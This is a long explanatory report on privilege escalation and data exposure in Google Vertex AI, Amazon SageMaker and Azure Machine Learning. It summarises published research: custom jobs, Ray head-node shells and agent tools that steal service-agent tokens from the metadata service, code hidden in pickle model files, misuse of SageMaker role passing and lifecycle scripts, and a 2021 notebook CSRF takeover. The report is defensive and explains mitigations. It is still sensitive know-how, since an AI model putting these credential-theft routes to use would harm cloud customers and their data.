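# Privilege escalation and data exposure in Google Vertex AI, Amazon SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning

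## How managed machine learning platforms run customer code

A managed machine learning platform is a cloud service for training, storing and serving machine learning models on computers that the provider supplies and maintains. The customer supplies the code and data, and the provider starts the machines, copies files onto them, runs the code and reclaims the machines when the work ends. Google's platform is Vertex AI, Amazon's is SageMaker and Microsoft's is Azure Machine Learning. Between 2021 and 2026, security researchers published ways to misuse all three. An attacker could gain permissions that no administrator had granted to the attacker's account (privilege escalation), read a customer's data, copy its models or run code on its machines. Most of these disclosures describe research demonstrations and are not linked to any known attack.

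Two of the product names have changed. Google announced a "Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform" at its Cloud Next conference, according to Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* describes it as an evolution of Vertex AI. Security researchers still write "Vertex AI". Amazon renamed its machine learning service SageMaker AI on 3 December 2024, and "SageMaker" now refers to a wider suite of data and analytics tools that includes it. Commands, policies and service addresses keep the old name, according to *What is Amazon SageMaker AI?* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In the security literature, "SageMaker" almost always means the machine learning service.

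Customers supply much the same things to each platform. Their code includes notebooks (documents made of short blocks of code that a data scientist can run one at a time), training scripts, and container images, which package a program with the libraries it needs. They also supply training data, as well as models they built themselves or downloaded from public repositories. Vertex AI also hosts agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call. Less visibly, customers give the platforms authority. AWS has customers pass SageMaker the roles that let it act on their resources during training and deployment. Azure Machine Learning gathers everything into a workspace, which, according to Microsoft's *What is an Azure Machine Learning workspace?*, depends on a storage account, a vault for secrets and a monitoring service, plus a registry for container images if the customer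 builds its own. Azure creates any of these that the customer does not provide.

Customers of a managed training platform pay to run their own programs, with whatever libraries they like, so a researcher who opens a command shell on a training machine is using the product as intended. A managed database also runs the provider's software on the provider's machines, but its customers send queries in a restricted language, and the provider would treat a customer running an operating-system command on the server as a break-in. On a training platform, shell access is not a security finding by itself. A finding has to show which files, whose models or which of the provider's internal systems the program could reach once it was running.

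### Attached identities and access tokens

The account a program runs under mostly determines what it can access. A permission allows one kind of operation, such as reading a file in storage or creating a training job. Administrators bundle permissions into roles and grant the roles to accounts. Programs need their own accounts because a training job that runs overnight has to open files with nobody there to type a password. A job, notebook, agent or endpoint runs under a non-human account called its attached identity, which the providers implement in different ways.

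Google Cloud does much of the work through service agents, which are accounts that Google creates and manages so that its services can act on a customer's resources. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, gives their internal name as "Per-Product, Per-Project Service Account". Vertex AI, for example, has separate service agents for each customer's project. Google also decides which permissions a service agent starts with, so a customer may be relying on an account that none of its staff configured.

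AWS uses the word "role" in a second sense, to mean an identity that a person or service can assume temporarily. A SageMaker notebook, job or endpoint assumes an execution role while it runs. The customer creates this role, gives it permissions, and attaches a trust policy that allows SageMaker to assume it. A user then "passes" the role when requesting a job. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* lists seventeen requests that pass a role, including those that create a notebook, a training job and a model. The user needs permission to pass the role but does not need the permissions attached to it.

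Azure's version is the managed identity, an account that Azure attaches to a resource so that code running there can obtain access tokens without a stored password. A system-assigned identity belongs to a single resource and is deleted with it. A user-assigned identity exists independently, and the customer can attach it to several resources. A workspace, its training machines and its endpoints can each have a managed identity. By default, the workspace's identity has Contributor rights (broad rights to create and change things) over the whole resource group that contains the workspace, and access to every secret in the vault. Microsoft states that users cannot obtain that identity's token. The customer's code can, by design, obtain tokens for the identities on training machines and endpoints.

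An access token is a short-lived credential that lets whoever holds it act as the identity it belongs to. Code usually gets one by sending a request to the metadata service, a local address on the cloud machine. It then attaches the token to its calls to storage or other services, which check the token and the identity's permissions. Azure's notebook machines offer an equivalent local endpoint, and Microsoft's *Create an Azure Machine Learning compute instance* explains how to use it. Customers therefore do not have to write passwords into their scripts. But any code on the machine that can reach the address can get a token, whether it is the data scientist's training script, a library that the script imported, or code hidden in a downloaded model. A token copied off the machine will generally work elsewhere until it expires.

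SageMaker has an optional setting called network isolation, which blocks all outbound network calls from the container and gives it no AWS credentials. SageMaker still uses the execution role to fetch the data and save the results, but it does so outside the container, as AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* explains. The code can therefore read its training data without having access to the role's credentials. However, it cannot call any other service while it runs, and much ordinary machine learning code is written to do so.

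An attached identity often has more access than the person who started the job, sometimes by the customer's choice. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services* recommends this arrangement for private data. An administrator lets the training machine's identity read the storage but gives individual data scientists no access, which keeps raw records out of their personal accounts. However, the data scientists still write the code that runs under that identity, and unless another control prevents it, the code can copy what it reads to a place they can open. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party induces a privileged program to use its permissions on that party's behalf. Training platforms are open to it because they run arbitrary code supplied by their users.

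### Projects, storage and ownership

Google Cloud divides resources into projects, each with its own permissions. The customer owns the customer project, but Vertex AI runs much of its machinery in tenant projects, which Google owns and uses to host a managed service's machines for a single customer. Hadad points out that the identities inside tenant projects connect Google's infrastructure to the customer's resources. Code in a tenant project may hold an identity with rights in the customer project. Because the code runs on Google's side of the boundary, it may also be able to read material that Google never meant to show customers.

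Similarly, an Azure customer's resources are in a subscription, but the machines that run notebooks belong to Microsoft and are outside that subscription, according to Trend Micro's *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service*. Owning a machine does not determine who must secure it, so each provider publishes a shared-responsibility model that divides security duties between itself and the customer. For example, Google cites this model in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* when it tells customers who use its published machine images to keep them up to date.

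Files mostly stay in storage that the customer owns. Google and AWS store them in buckets, which are named containers for files. AWS's storage service is called S3. Azure groups its containers and file shares under a storage account. Anyone with the storage account key has full control of that account, while a SAS token is a signed link that grants specified rights until it expires. Azure Machine Learning can save either credential in the workspace's vault, where other workspace users with sufficient permissions can retrieve it. With identity-based access, the platform saves no credential, and the storage service instead checks the identity of whoever requests access.

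### One model from notebook to endpoint

A company that wants to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on the company's own records, might start in a notebook. On Azure, the notebook runs on a compute instance, a Microsoft-managed workstation assigned to a single user. Its files are stored in a file share in the workspace's storage account, which the customer owns. The customer can give the compute instance a managed identity. *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, by the security firm NetSPI, reports that code in a notebook can also obtain a token for the person running it, because single sign-on is a default feature. SageMaker notebooks run on AWS-managed machines under a notebook execution role, which is separate from the data scientist's own role, and read their data from S3. Google's current notebook product is Colab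 Enterprise.

Data scientists experiment in the notebook and submit a training job for long computations. SageMaker provisions machines for the job and releases them afterwards, as AWS's *SageMaker AI Training Jobs* describes. The job reads its data from S3 and writes the trained model back there under the execution role the user passed, which may well be the notebook's role. In *Identity and access management*, a section of an older white paper kept for reference, AWS acknowledges that reusing the notebook's role works but advises a separate role for training, so that end users do not receive more rights than they need.

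Azure runs the job on a compute cluster. If the data connection has a saved credential, such as a storage account key, the job uses it, even when the user has asked to run the job under their own identity. Without a saved credential, the job can run as the person who submitted it, or under the cluster's managed identity if that person specified nothing. The same script can therefore reach different data depending on a setting that somebody else may have chosen when connecting the storage.

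Vertex AI spreads the work across several projects. According to *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tuning takes place in a tenant project dedicated to the customer project, while the custom jobs that carry the customer's code run in a different tenant project. These jobs ran under the AI Platform Custom Code Service Agent, whose default permissions extended to the customer project and its storage.

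The finished model then goes into a registry, the catalogue from which the platform deploys models. No customer code has to run at this stage, but the files that will run later are already in storage. When a customer uploads a model through Google's Python library, the library copies the files to a staging bucket, normally in the customer's project, and registers the model with a reference to them. A Vertex AI service agent reads the files from that bucket when the customer deploys the model. On Azure, the registered model belongs to the workspace, and its files are kept in the associated storage. On SageMaker, the request to create a model includes its own execution role, which the endpoint later uses.

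A fine-tuned language model differs from an ordinary machine learning model because the provider owns most of it. The customer contributes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to the base model. Unit 42 found that Google's console let customers export an ordinary model to a bucket but disabled export for a tuned language model.

The last component is the endpoint, the address where applications send questions to the model and receive its answers. Google serves the model from another tenant project, in a container on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed together to run containers). In Unit 42's test, the container ran under an account named custom-online-prediction, distinct from the service agent that ran the training job. On SageMaker, the container hosting the model assumes the model's execution role. On Azure, Microsoft provisions and patches the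 machine, and the customer's container runs under the endpoint's identity. If that identity is system-assigned, Microsoft automatically gives it the right to pull container images from the workspace's registry, read the workspace's default storage and write metrics. Access to the default storage is convenient because the model's files are there, but the storage may also hold much other data, since files that users upload to the workspace go there by default.

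### Why loading a model can run code

On these platforms, a trained model often comes with a program as well as its numerical data. A model exported from Vertex AI, for instance, includes a file that names the container image to run. Even without an attached program, the model file itself may be able to execute code.

Loading a model can run code because many Python models are saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, or with Joblib, a library that wraps it. A Python object can be an arbitrary structure that needs a particular procedure to rebuild it, so pickle lets a class define a method called `__reduce__`, which specifies a function and its arguments. The file records both. When another program loads the file, Python calls the function to rebuild the object.

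In a legitimate model file, the function only assembles the model. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and can choose one that runs other commands. Hadad explains that the code runs when the file is loaded, before any validation of the result. Testing the model's accuracy afterwards is too late to stop it. Python's developers have long documented this property, and the general remedy is to load such files only from trusted sources or to use a format that stores only weights.

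On a managed platform, models load unattended inside the serving container, where an attached identity and its token are available. Permission to replace a model file in a bucket can therefore amount to permission to run code under the endpoint's identity. An administrator who grants write access to storage may not realise this, because the role is described only as permission to change files. Microsoft gives a similar warning about the workspace's storage account, which contains code and executables for the workspace's machines.

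### Inside and outside starting points

An attacker who starts inside already has limited access to the victim's cloud environment, perhaps through a stolen password, a compromised laptop or their own employee account. In Unit 42's research on custom jobs, the attacker needed only one permission in the customer project, the right to create such a job. In NetSPI's research, the attacker had read and write access to the storage account behind an Azure workspace and needed no rights in the machine learning service.

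An attacker who starts outside has no account, role or password in the victim's environment. In the attack Hadad describes, the attacker needed their own Google Cloud project, in any organisation, and the victim's project ID, which is often publicly discoverable. Someone who uploads a malicious model to a public repository also starts outside, but has to wait for a customer to deploy it.

Flaws open to outsiders are more alarming, since anyone can try them, but flaws that require existing access also matter. Companies give data scientists narrow accounts so that one stolen password does not expose everything. If the right to start a training job in practice includes the right to read every bucket in the project, the narrow account does not provide that protection, and the administrator who assigned it has misjudged the risk. An outsider can also gain inside access. In Hadad's demonstration,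 once the victim had deployed the altered model, the outsider's code fetched the serving container's credentials from the metadata service and sent them out, which let the outsider act under the container's identity.

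## Vertex AI jobs and agents with more access than their users

Between November 2024 and March 2026, two security companies published four demonstrations in which code running on Vertex AI took over one of Google's service agents. The attacks started from different permissions and used different parts of the platform, but followed much the same sequence.

A person with a narrow permission, such as the right to create training jobs, can use it to run any code they choose on a machine that has a service agent attached. The code fetches the service agent's token from the metadata service. With that token, the person can open files in Cloud Storage or tables in BigQuery that their own account could not open.

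Vertex AI checks that the person is allowed to create a job, and Cloud Storage checks that the service agent is allowed to read the file, but neither checks whether the person who wrote the code is allowed to read the file. The attack is therefore a confused deputy problem, with the running job as the deputy.

A platform can close this gap by also checking whether the person may use the account that their code will run under. AWS does this by requiring users to have permission to pass a role. Google does it for service accounts, the non-human accounts that customers create and manage themselves. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell*, a person who attaches such an account to a training job needs the `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` permission on that account. But when a job runs under Google's default service agent, permission to create the job has been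 enough.

The default accounts also have wide access. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) point out in *Double Agent*, their report for the security company XM Cyber, that Google often automatically gives service agents broad permissions across a whole project. This presumably saves new customers some work, since a first training job can read its data without anyone configuring an account. But any code running as the service agent can also reach data unrelated to the job.

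### Custom jobs

Unit 42's ModeLeak research, published in November 2024, described two flaws. One let an attacker steal deployed models, and the other let a user with permission to create custom jobs gain access to the project's data.

A custom job runs a container image that the user supplies. Starting with only the permission `aiplatform.customJobs.create`, Unit 42 submitted an image containing a backdoor and got a command shell on the training machine. From there, the researchers obtained the credentials of the Custom Code Service Agent. This service agent could create storage buckets, read, write to and delete any bucket in the project, and access every BigQuery table. It could also list the project's service accounts and had permission to issue access tokens in the name of other accounts, although Unit 42 does not report using that permission.

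The researchers also found a script that Google used to set up the virtual machine. It contained details of internal Google repositories of container images, and they downloaded images that their original account could not open. They could not determine how serious this was, because Google grants access to a whole repository at a time and they did not know how much of the content Google meant to protect.

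Unit 42 says Google then fixed these specific issues, but it does not describe the changes. SC Media, a security trade publication, also reported both ModeLeak flaws as fixed and did not explain how.

Google's later documentation shows that it did not make the most obvious repair, which would have been to permanently reduce the service agent's access to data. As of July 2026, the permissions listed in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* still let the Custom Code Service Agent create and delete buckets, read and change the files in them, and read, export and update BigQuery tables. (IAM, or identity and access management, is Google Cloud's system of roles and permissions.) The same page warns administrators that permission to create custom jobs "effectively grants editor-level access to other services" in the project, and names Cloud Storage and BigQuery as examples.

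Google may have closed the internal image repositories to the service agent or limited what the agent's tokens could do, but neither Google nor Unit 42 has confirmed either change. The fix changes little for customers, who should still assume that anyone who can create a custom job can read and change the project's data.

Google had published part of this warning earlier, in May 2025. *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese edition of Google Cloud's access guide, said that service agents' permissions could include read-only access to all of a project's Cloud Storage and BigQuery data. "Read-only" understates the access of the Custom Code Service Agent, which Unit 42 had already found could write to buckets and delete them.

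### A root shell for a read-only role

In research published in January 2026, XM Cyber reached the same service agent starting with much weaker access. Ray is an open-source library for spreading Python programs across many machines, and Google offers it as a managed feature called Ray on Vertex AI. One machine in each Ray cluster, the head node, coordinates the others. When a customer creates a cluster, Google automatically attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node.

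Google's web console shows a link labelled "Head node interactive shell" on the cluster's page. Shparaga and Hasson found that the link worked for an account with only two permissions, `aiplatform.persistentResources.get` and `aiplatform.persistentResources.list`, which let a user list clusters and view their details. The shell ran as root, the account with full control of the machine, and the researchers could obtain the service agent's token from it. Both permissions belong to the Vertex AI Viewer role, which administrators give to people who are meant to have read-only access.

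The attack works only if the project already contains a Ray cluster, since the Viewer role does not include permission to create one. The cluster must also run under the default service agent. If its creator chose a different account, the attacker would get that account's access instead.

The token gave less access than the service agent's role because Google access tokens also carry scopes, which limit the Google services they can be used with. A request succeeds only if both the role and the scopes allow it. The Custom Code Service Agent's role includes permission to issue access tokens for other service accounts and to sign data on their behalf, which might have let a Viewer act as any service account in the project, including one with administrator rights. Shparaga and Hasson tested this and found that the scopes blocked identity-management operations. The token could still read and write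 storage buckets, BigQuery resources and logs.

Suppose a retailer's analyst checks the progress of training runs and has only the Vertex AI Viewer role on the project. Engineers keep order histories in the project's buckets and BigQuery tables, and have created a Ray cluster with the default settings. The table below compares what the analyst can do directly, according to Google's role list, with what the analyst could do through the cluster if the shell link works as it did in XM Cyber's test.

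| Resource | Directly, with the Viewer role | Through the Ray cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The Ray cluster | View its details | Open a root shell on the head node |
| Files in the project's buckets | No access | Read and write |
| BigQuery tables | No access | Read and write |
| The project's logs | No access | Read and write |
| Access tokens for other service accounts | No access | In the service agent's role, but blocked by the token's scopes |

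The analyst could therefore copy or alter the retailer's order histories, although the administrator had granted no access to data. The storage requests would also carry the service agent's identity, so an investigator who looked only at those requests might mistake them for the cluster's ordinary work.

There is no public confirmation that Google has closed this route. As of July 2026, the Viewer role still included both permissions, and Google Cloud's *Monitor your Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* still told customers to debug clusters through the head node shell. That page names no permission for opening the shell and refers readers to the instructions for shells on training jobs. As of January 2026, those instructions required permission to create, view and cancel custom jobs, and a Viewer can only view them. If Google applied the same rule to Ray clusters, a Viewer could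 not open the shell, but XM Cyber's researchers reported opening it with that role. An administrator can check a particular project by trying the link from a test account with only the Viewer role.

In the meantime, Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to review who has the Viewer role and to reserve the two cluster permissions for people who need access to the machines. Those permissions are part of a predefined role, so an administrator would have to write a custom role without them. Google recommends custom roles over its predefined ones because the predefined roles often contain more permissions than a person needs.

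### Replacing the code of a deployed agent

XM Cyber's other finding concerned Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents. Google's newer documentation calls it Agent Runtime, and its permission names use "reasoning engine" for a deployed agent. Developers can build these agents with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). An agent's tools are functions that its language model can call, for instance to look up an exchange rate, and they can contain any Python code. When a developer deploys the agent, the ADK saves the code with pickle and uploads it to a staging bucket.

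Shparaga and Hasson put code for remote access in a currency conversion tool and updated an existing agent with the tool. The code ran when the attacker or an ordinary user asked the agent a question that made it call the tool. This gave the researchers a shell on the machine running the agent, where they could obtain the token of the default Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

The researchers started with the `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update` permission. An attacker would normally also need to write the new code to the staging bucket, but the researchers found that a public bucket from any account would work, so they needed no storage permissions in the victim's project. They could then list the project's buckets and read the files in them, along with every chat session and the agents' memories, which are facts that an agent keeps from one conversation to the next. The service agent's permissions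 also cover changing and deleting memories, so an attacker could in principle alter the facts an agent has stored about a customer.

How much access an attacker gains depends on the role they already have. Google's Vertex AI editor role lets its holder update agents and access sessions and memories, but it gives no access to storage, so an editor would gain the contents of the buckets. Someone with a custom role containing little more than the update permission would also gain access to the conversations.

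In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* (separate research, despite the similar title) described reaching the same service agent by deploying a new agent. The researchers built it with the ADK and gave it a tool that requested the service agent's credentials from the metadata service and returned them in the agent's reply. With those credentials they could read every storage bucket in the customer project but not change anything there, because the four storage permissions involved only allow listing and reading.

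Part of the risk Unit 42 describes is that a company could download and deploy a helpful-looking agent written by an outsider. This is plausible because developers share ready-made agents, and the company's own staff would supply the permission to deploy one. However, the researchers deployed their own agent in a controlled environment, so they showed what a malicious agent could do once deployed, but not how easily an outsider could get a company to accept one.

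Google changed the ADK's deployment process after the discovery, and Unit 42 cautions that the code it published may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the service agent's permissions. In Google's role list of July 2026, the service agent's role still includes the four storage permissions. The role also lets the service agent create, deploy and delete model endpoints, and obtain tokens for reading source-code repositories that the customer has linked to the project.

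### Google's container images and Workspace data

The credentials also gave access to resources belonging to Google. The project's deployment logs contained the names of restricted Google repositories holding container images. A normal user account could not open these repositories, but Unit 42 used the service agent's token to download images that form the core of Agent Engine. The researchers also listed the repositories and discovered more restricted images. An attacker could search such images for flaws, which is easier than probing the service from outside.

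The token also gave access to buckets in the tenant project that hosted the agent. These buckets contained the deployment files, including a Dockerfile (the instructions for building a container image) that named internal Google projects and a restricted Google bucket. Unit 42 tried to open the restricted bucket but was denied access. The tenant project's buckets also held the agent's code in a pickle file. Unit 42 warned that an attacker might be able to alter this file, but did not test this.

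Read access to Google's images exposes its proprietary code. Write access would be far more serious, because a single compromised agent might then affect every customer whose agents used the altered image. Unit 42 raised this possibility with Google's security team, and Google confirmed that controls that cannot be overridden stop the service agent from altering production images. Unit 42 does not report an independent attempt to break those controls, but its findings do not contradict Google's statement.

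Unit 42 also found that the agent's token had very broad scopes, covering Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which are part of Google Workspace. The researchers did not read anyone's email. An agent would need a matching permission as well as the scope, and Google does not grant the Workspace permissions by default. But if an administrator later gives the agent access to some Workspace data, the scopes will not restrict a stolen token, and customers could not narrow the scopes.

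Each service agent was restricted mainly by one of Google's two layers of control, its role or its token's scopes. On the Ray cluster, the Custom Code Service Agent had a very powerful role, but the token's scopes prevented the role's most dangerous use. In Agent Engine, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent had broad scopes, but its role limited it to reading storage and kept it away from Workspace data. A seemingly minor change to the more restrictive layer could therefore widen an attacker's access considerably.

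### From 2024 to 2026

The four demonstrations involve only two service agents. Unit 42's custom job and XM Cyber's Ray cluster both led to the Custom Code Service Agent, which could read and write the project's storage and BigQuery data in both cases. An attacker needed permission to create a job in 2024, but only permission to view a cluster in 2026. Google's 2024 fix may have made custom jobs safer, but it left the service agent's access in place, and researchers later found another way to run code under that account.

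Something similar seems to have happened with Google's internal images. Unit 42 downloaded restricted images with the Custom Code Service Agent's credentials in 2024 and with the Reasoning Engine Service Agent's credentials in 2026, possibly from different repositories. If Google withdrew the first agent's access after ModeLeak, it had evidently not checked or corrected the second's in the same way.

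The clearest change has been to Google's documentation, which the company revised after Unit 42's 2026 disclosure to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents. The role list now includes the warning about custom jobs described above and another that permission to create a reasoning engine implies read access to the project's stored files. The second warning mentions only creating an agent, but XM Cyber's attack involved updating an existing one. An administrator who took the warning literally might remove developers' permission to create agents but leave their permission to update them, which gave the same access to files in XM Cyber's test.

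These warnings are relevant to whether the behaviour is a flaw. Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", although it passed the report to its product team to decide whether to make a fix. There is a reasonable argument for Google's position on custom jobs. People who train models need to run code against data, and Google now tells administrators plainly that the permission is powerful, so they have a chance to learn what it includes before granting it.

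The argument is much weaker for the Ray shell. Google describes the Viewer role as giving access to view resources, with no warning about clusters. An administrator who read this description carefully would have no reason to expect that a Viewer could write to a BigQuery table. Shparaga and Hasson define escalation as an action that yields privileges beyond those needed to perform it, and the Viewer's shell is a very clear case.

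### Replacing the default service agent

Google suggested to Unit 42 that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account, a practice it calls "Bring Your Own Service Account". The customer creates the account, gives it access only to the data a particular job or agent needs, and selects it when setting up that workload. A stolen token then gives access only to that data. If the retailer's engineers had given their Ray cluster an account that could read only a single bucket of product photographs, the analyst with the shell could have copied the photographs but not the order histories.

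Customers can use their own service account for most of the features involved in the research. Google Cloud's guide to custom service accounts covers custom jobs, other kinds of training job and deployed models. Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists a custom service account among the advanced options for a new cluster. For agents, Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* gives the customer's own account as the alternative to the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. However, the customer's account cannot pull container images from Google's image registry, so Vertex AI still uses a default account for that step.

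A custom account also adds a permission check that the default arrangement lacks. A person needs `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` to attach the account to a training job or to open a shell on a colleague's job that uses it. The administrator can then decide separately who may run jobs and who may use each account's access.

The protection depends on who controls the setting. A Viewer cannot create a Ray cluster, so a Viewer who opens the shell gets whatever account the cluster's creator chose, and replacing the service agent is an effective defence. Each custom job has its own setting, so an attacker who can create jobs can presumably submit one that leaves it out and get the default service agent. Giving every legitimate job its own account still helps if one of them imports a malicious library or runs an altered container image. But it does not restrain a malicious person with permission to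 create jobs, and the main defence against such a person is to grant that permission sparingly.

Some customers also use VPC Service Controls, a Google Cloud feature that draws a boundary around a set of services. According to Google Cloud, a training shell inside the boundary cannot reach the public internet or Google Cloud resources outside it. This makes it harder to take data out, but it does not reduce what the attached identity can read inside. The customer also has to add Google's notebook service to the list of restricted services, because if only Vertex AI is on the list, people can still open the shells from machines outside the boundary.

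Google has since introduced a more thorough alternative for agents, called agent identity. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says that each agent gets its own identity, which lasts as long as the agent does. By default, the agent can use models, write its own logs and metrics, and reach its own sessions, memories and sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). It cannot read the project's buckets unless an administrator grants that access separately. Google Cloud's overview adds that different workloads do not share an agent identity by default and that other accounts cannot impersonate it.

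The access tokens also differ, because Google ties each one to a certificate held in the agent's own runtime environment. Using the token anywhere else fails with an error. Customers can switch this protection off if agents need to share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

Agent identity would help against the attacks that XM Cyber and Unit 42 demonstrated, because a token copied out of the agent would be useless and the identity would have no default access to the project's files. But a malicious tool runs inside the agent's own environment, where the token still works, so it could use any access that the administrator had granted to the agent. Under Google's instructions, a customer can create an identity first and add the agent's code later through an update. Permission to update an agent therefore remains, in effect, permission to act with that agent's access, so administrators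 have as much reason as before to restrict it.

The customer has to select agent identity when creating an agent. Agents without it still run under either the Reasoning Engine Service Agent or a service account the customer supplied. Google's console shows the identity of every deployed agent in a project, so an administrator can find the ones that still use the service agent and could read files they don't need.

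## Default roles and notebook access in Amazon SageMaker

In SageMaker, the customer chooses an execution role for each notebook, job and endpoint, and AWS checks that the person making the request may pass that role. SageMaker has no direct equivalent of the service agents that Vertex AI uses by default, so the risk depends on which role AWS offers as the default and who may pass more privileged ones.

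### Who may pass a role

A SageMaker administrator can set up a domain, which holds a team's user profiles and working environments, and give it a default execution role, so users do not always pick a role themselves. A user's private workspaces use the role in that user's profile, while shared workspaces use a separate default. If an administrator edits a role, AWS applies the change to every user and workspace that assumes it.

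The `iam:PassRole` permission governs the choice. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* lists three conditions that must hold before a service can use a role. The user must have permission to pass the role, the role's trust policy must name the service, and the user and the role must belong to the same AWS account. AWS does not check whether the role grants more permissions than the user already has. It leaves that check to the administrator and advises against letting users pass such roles.

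Suppose an insurer keeps medical claims in one bucket and gives an analyst access only to marketing data. The analyst can also create notebooks and pass any role to SageMaker. An engineer has already made an execution role for a fraud model, and that role can read the claims. If the analyst creates a notebook with the engineer's role and opens it, any code run there can read the claims, even though every access check has worked as designed.

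The trust policy limits how much access the analyst can gain. If an administrator role trusts only the insurer's IT staff, SageMaker cannot assume it, so the analyst cannot use it this way. The analyst can still gain the access of the strongest roles in the account that do trust SageMaker.

AWS's managed policy *AmazonSageMakerFullAccess* lets anyone who has it pass any role in the account to SageMaker. AWS attaches it automatically when a customer creates a SageMaker execution role through the usual console steps. The policy also allows creating notebooks and training jobs, so code in a notebook with such a role could start a job under a stronger execution role, even if the person using the notebook has no permission of their own to pass roles.

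AWS also publishes a sample notebook policy with the same wildcard. A stricter version published alongside it limits the notebook to named files and container images but still lets it pass any role to SageMaker. This seems to conflict with AWS's post on `iam:PassRole`, which recommends avoiding the wildcard in most cases because it can lead to unintended privilege escalation. A notebook that launches training jobs needs permission to pass only one role.

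AWS does not log a separate event when someone passes a role, so investigators have to look for the role in the event that created or changed the notebook or job. detection.fyi's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* is a monitoring rule for this purpose. It recommends letting each person pass only approved roles with narrow permissions.

### Changing the code on an existing notebook

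AWS checks `iam:PassRole` only when someone creates a resource with a role or gives an existing resource a new role. Changing the code that runs under the role does not trigger the check. SageMaker lets administrators write lifecycle configurations, which are scripts that run when a notebook is created or started. Grzelak showed in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*, a post for the security company Plerion, that a person who can attach a new script to somebody else's notebook and restart it can run code under that notebook's execution role without permission to pass the role.

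Lifecycle scripts always run as root, even when root access is turned off for the notebook's users, according to AWS's *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance*. On the same page, AWS warns that anyone who can change these scripts and manage notebooks can run code with the role's credentials, and recommends giving that permission only to trusted administrators.

Grzelak reported the behaviour to AWS but doubted that it was a vulnerability, calling it an "unfortunate side effect of the design choices of the platform". That seems fair, since startup scripts are useful and AWS documents what they can do. But `sagemaker:UpdateNotebookInstance` sounds like a permission for routine maintenance, so an administrator who has carefully restricted role passing could easily leave a large group with it. Grzelak suggests watching the logs for people who stop, update and restart notebooks they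 do not normally manage.

### The default role that could write to every bucket

SageMaker may give a powerful role to a user who never chose one. In 2025, Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* examined the roles that AWS creates or recommends when a customer first sets up a service. SageMaker's Quick Setup, an option intended for single users, created an execution role whose name began with `AmazonSageMaker-ExecutionRole`. A custom policy allowed the role to read and write files in any S3 bucket in the account.

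Write access to S3 can let an attacker tamper with other AWS services, because they keep their scripts and templates there. Aqua demonstrated this with Glue, an AWS service for preparing and moving data. The researchers built a malicious model for Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and included a file of Python code that SageMaker runs when it loads the model. Once a user had deployed the model, the code searched the account for the buckets that hold Glue's job scripts and added a backdoor to every script. The backdoor would steal a Glue job's credentials the next time the job ran.

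Hugging Face's software has a setting that blocks code supplied with a model from running. The setting made no difference in Aqua's test because it does not control how SageMaker loads models, so a data scientist who had switched it on could still have run the attacker's code.

Aqua also described how an attacker could go on to take over the whole account. AWS CloudFormation creates resources from templates, some of which are stored in S3 until someone deploys them. An attacker with write access to the bucket could add an administrator role to a template, and CloudFormation would create that role on deployment. The person deploying the template would need permission to create such roles, which is common among people who set up infrastructure. Aqua described this as a possible attack starting from Glue, whose default role also had full access to S3. The SageMaker role could write to the same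 buckets, so an attacker in a notebook could have skipped Glue.

AWS told Aqua that SageMaker and the other services were "operating as expected", but it changed the defaults anyway. It limited SageMaker's default role to the buckets created during setup and made similar changes for two other services. Existing roles kept their old permissions, so AWS emailed the affected customers. A company that ignored the email could still be running notebooks under a role that can access every bucket.

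The ready-made policy AmazonSageMakerFullAccess also appears to leave the route from SageMaker to Glue open. It lets a role read, write and delete files in any bucket with `aws-glue` in its name, and the names of Glue's script buckets begin with `aws-glue-assets`. An execution role with this policy could therefore alter Glue scripts unless another control, such as the bucket's own policy, prevented it. AWS is unlikely to withdraw the permission. It says its services do not remove permissions from ready-made policies because doing so could break customers' existing systems. Customers who want a narrower role have to write the policy themselves.

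### A notebook takeover through the browser in 2021

The attacks described so far need either an account inside the customer's environment or a customer who deploys a malicious model. In 2021, Gafnit Amiga of the security company Lightspin found a flaw that an attacker could exploit from a separate AWS account. AWS has since fixed it. Amiga's write-up, republished by Security Boulevard as *AWS SageMaker Jupyter Notebook Instance Takeover* (2021), describes a cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in.

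SageMaker gave each notebook its own web address under a parent domain that all customers shared. A page at one of these addresses could set a cookie for the whole parent domain, and the browser would then send that cookie to other customers' notebooks. JupyterLab, the notebook's web interface, checked for forged requests by comparing a value in the request with a value in a cookie. Amiga controlled the page served by the attacking notebook, so that page could set a cookie with a known value and put the same value in its requests. The server did not check which site a request had come from.

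The forged requests installed a malicious extension in the victim's JupyterLab. When the victim next opened the notebook, the extension ran commands on the machine and collected the execution role's credentials from the metadata service. An attacker could use these credentials to read S3 buckets and do whatever else the role allowed.

The attack was suitable for a chosen target but awkward to use on a large scale because it had several preconditions. The attacker had to know the address of the victim's notebook, which usually came from the notebook's name. The victim had to be logged in to AWS, open the attacker's link and click on the page. Chrome also withheld cookies from most requests of this kind unless the cookies were less than two minutes old, so Amiga's page made the browser log in to the notebook again.

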